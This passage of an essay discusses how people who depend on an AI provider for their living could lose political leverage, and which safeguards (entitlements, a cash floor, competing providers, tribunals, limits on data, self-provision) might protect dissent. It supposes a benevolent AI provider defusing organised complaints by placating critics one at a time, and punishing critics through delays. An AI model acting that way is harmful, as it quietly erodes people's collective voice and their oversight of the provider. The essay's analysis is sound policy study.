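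People might also lose the habit of organising. In Marienthal, where Jahoda did her research, unemployed residents had far more free time but read less and took less part in political organisations. But they were also poor and discouraged, and well-fed people might behave differently. Many students and pensioners are politically active, and people with a guaranteed living would have less to fear from an employer.

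A benevolent provider could also weaken organised dissent by satisfying critics one at a time. Suppose Mara is petitioning to keep a hall she shares with her neighbours. If the provider gives her a rehearsal room of her own as soon as she complains, she may drop the petition, and her less articulate neighbours will lose the hall. The provider has not threatened or bribed anyone, and may only want to make her happy. But if it settles each complaint separately, people will rarely discover that others have the same one. It could avoid this by publishing the complaints it receives and putting people with similar ones in touch.

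People who depend on the AI might eventually also lose the means to press their demands. The Pullman workers had some power because their strike stopped trains. People who do no necessary work can still vote, sue, speak and march, but they can't strike.

### Which safeguards would help

An unconditional entitlement would make it much harder to punish individuals. If the law gives every adult the same amount, a government can't cut off one critic without openly breaking the rule, and cutting everyone's share would anger its own supporters. Alaska pays nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund. When the governor roughly halved it in 2016, the next election for governor was largely about restoring it. But the state's highest court ruled in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to the full amount, so an entitlement protects people only as far as the law guarantees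 it. Housing and medical care are also harder to distribute equally, which leaves more room for favouritism.

A cash floor guarantees everyone part of their share as money, which they could use to hire a hall, print leaflets or support a neighbour in trouble with the provider. Even 10 of a household's 100 credits could be valuable for this. But the money has to be hard to trace or withhold. Venezuela's government also sent cash through the Fatherland Card, and Penfold saw those payments as another way of buying votes. People also need independent sellers, since a provider that owned the only printing press could refuse to print the leaflets.

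With several providers, Mara could criticise one and move to another. The providers would need separate owners and records, and a law against sharing lists of troublesome customers, because competition did not stop the Hollywood studios from keeping a common blacklist. Hirschman's railway example also suggests that if the most demanding people all leave for a better provider, those who remain may lose their best advocates. A rule that providers must accept anyone, on the same terms, would reduce this risk.

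An independent tribunal would help when nobody can tell a punishment from a coincidence. The three men whom Pullman's company laid off could not make the company prove it had no work for them. A tribunal could require a provider to explain why a critic waited two years for a repair, and compare her wait with those of similar households. The provider should also have to keep supplying her until the tribunal decides. But if the judges' own homes and food depend on the provider's discretion, the judges are as vulnerable to retaliation as the people who appeal to them.

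Limits on data are useful because nobody can deliberately punish dissent that they don't know about. Delivering food doesn't require knowing who signed a petition. But detailed knowledge of what people read, eat and play may reveal their politics anyway, so a provider that tailors everything to each person can't easily avoid finding out. People can also reveal their politics themselves. In the Brazilian study, nearly half of those surveyed publicly declared their support for a candidate, for example with a flag on the house. They were more likely to do so during a drought, when they needed a politician's help more.

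Such misuse also occurs in democracies. In 2023 an Australian royal commission found that a minister had abused his power by using welfare recipients' personal information in the media, partly to discourage criticism of an automated debt-collection scheme.

Some of the best evidence is for means of self-provision, such as land, tools, solar panels and water tanks, because the cisterns and the Ugandan grants both seem to have made people more willing to oppose those in office. These can be useful without replacing the provider. A street with a month's food in its cellars could keep up a dispute with the provider for longer than one with only a few days' food. But the protection is uneven, because a healthy family with a garden could hold out for a season, while a neighbour with diabetes could hold out only until her insulin ran out.
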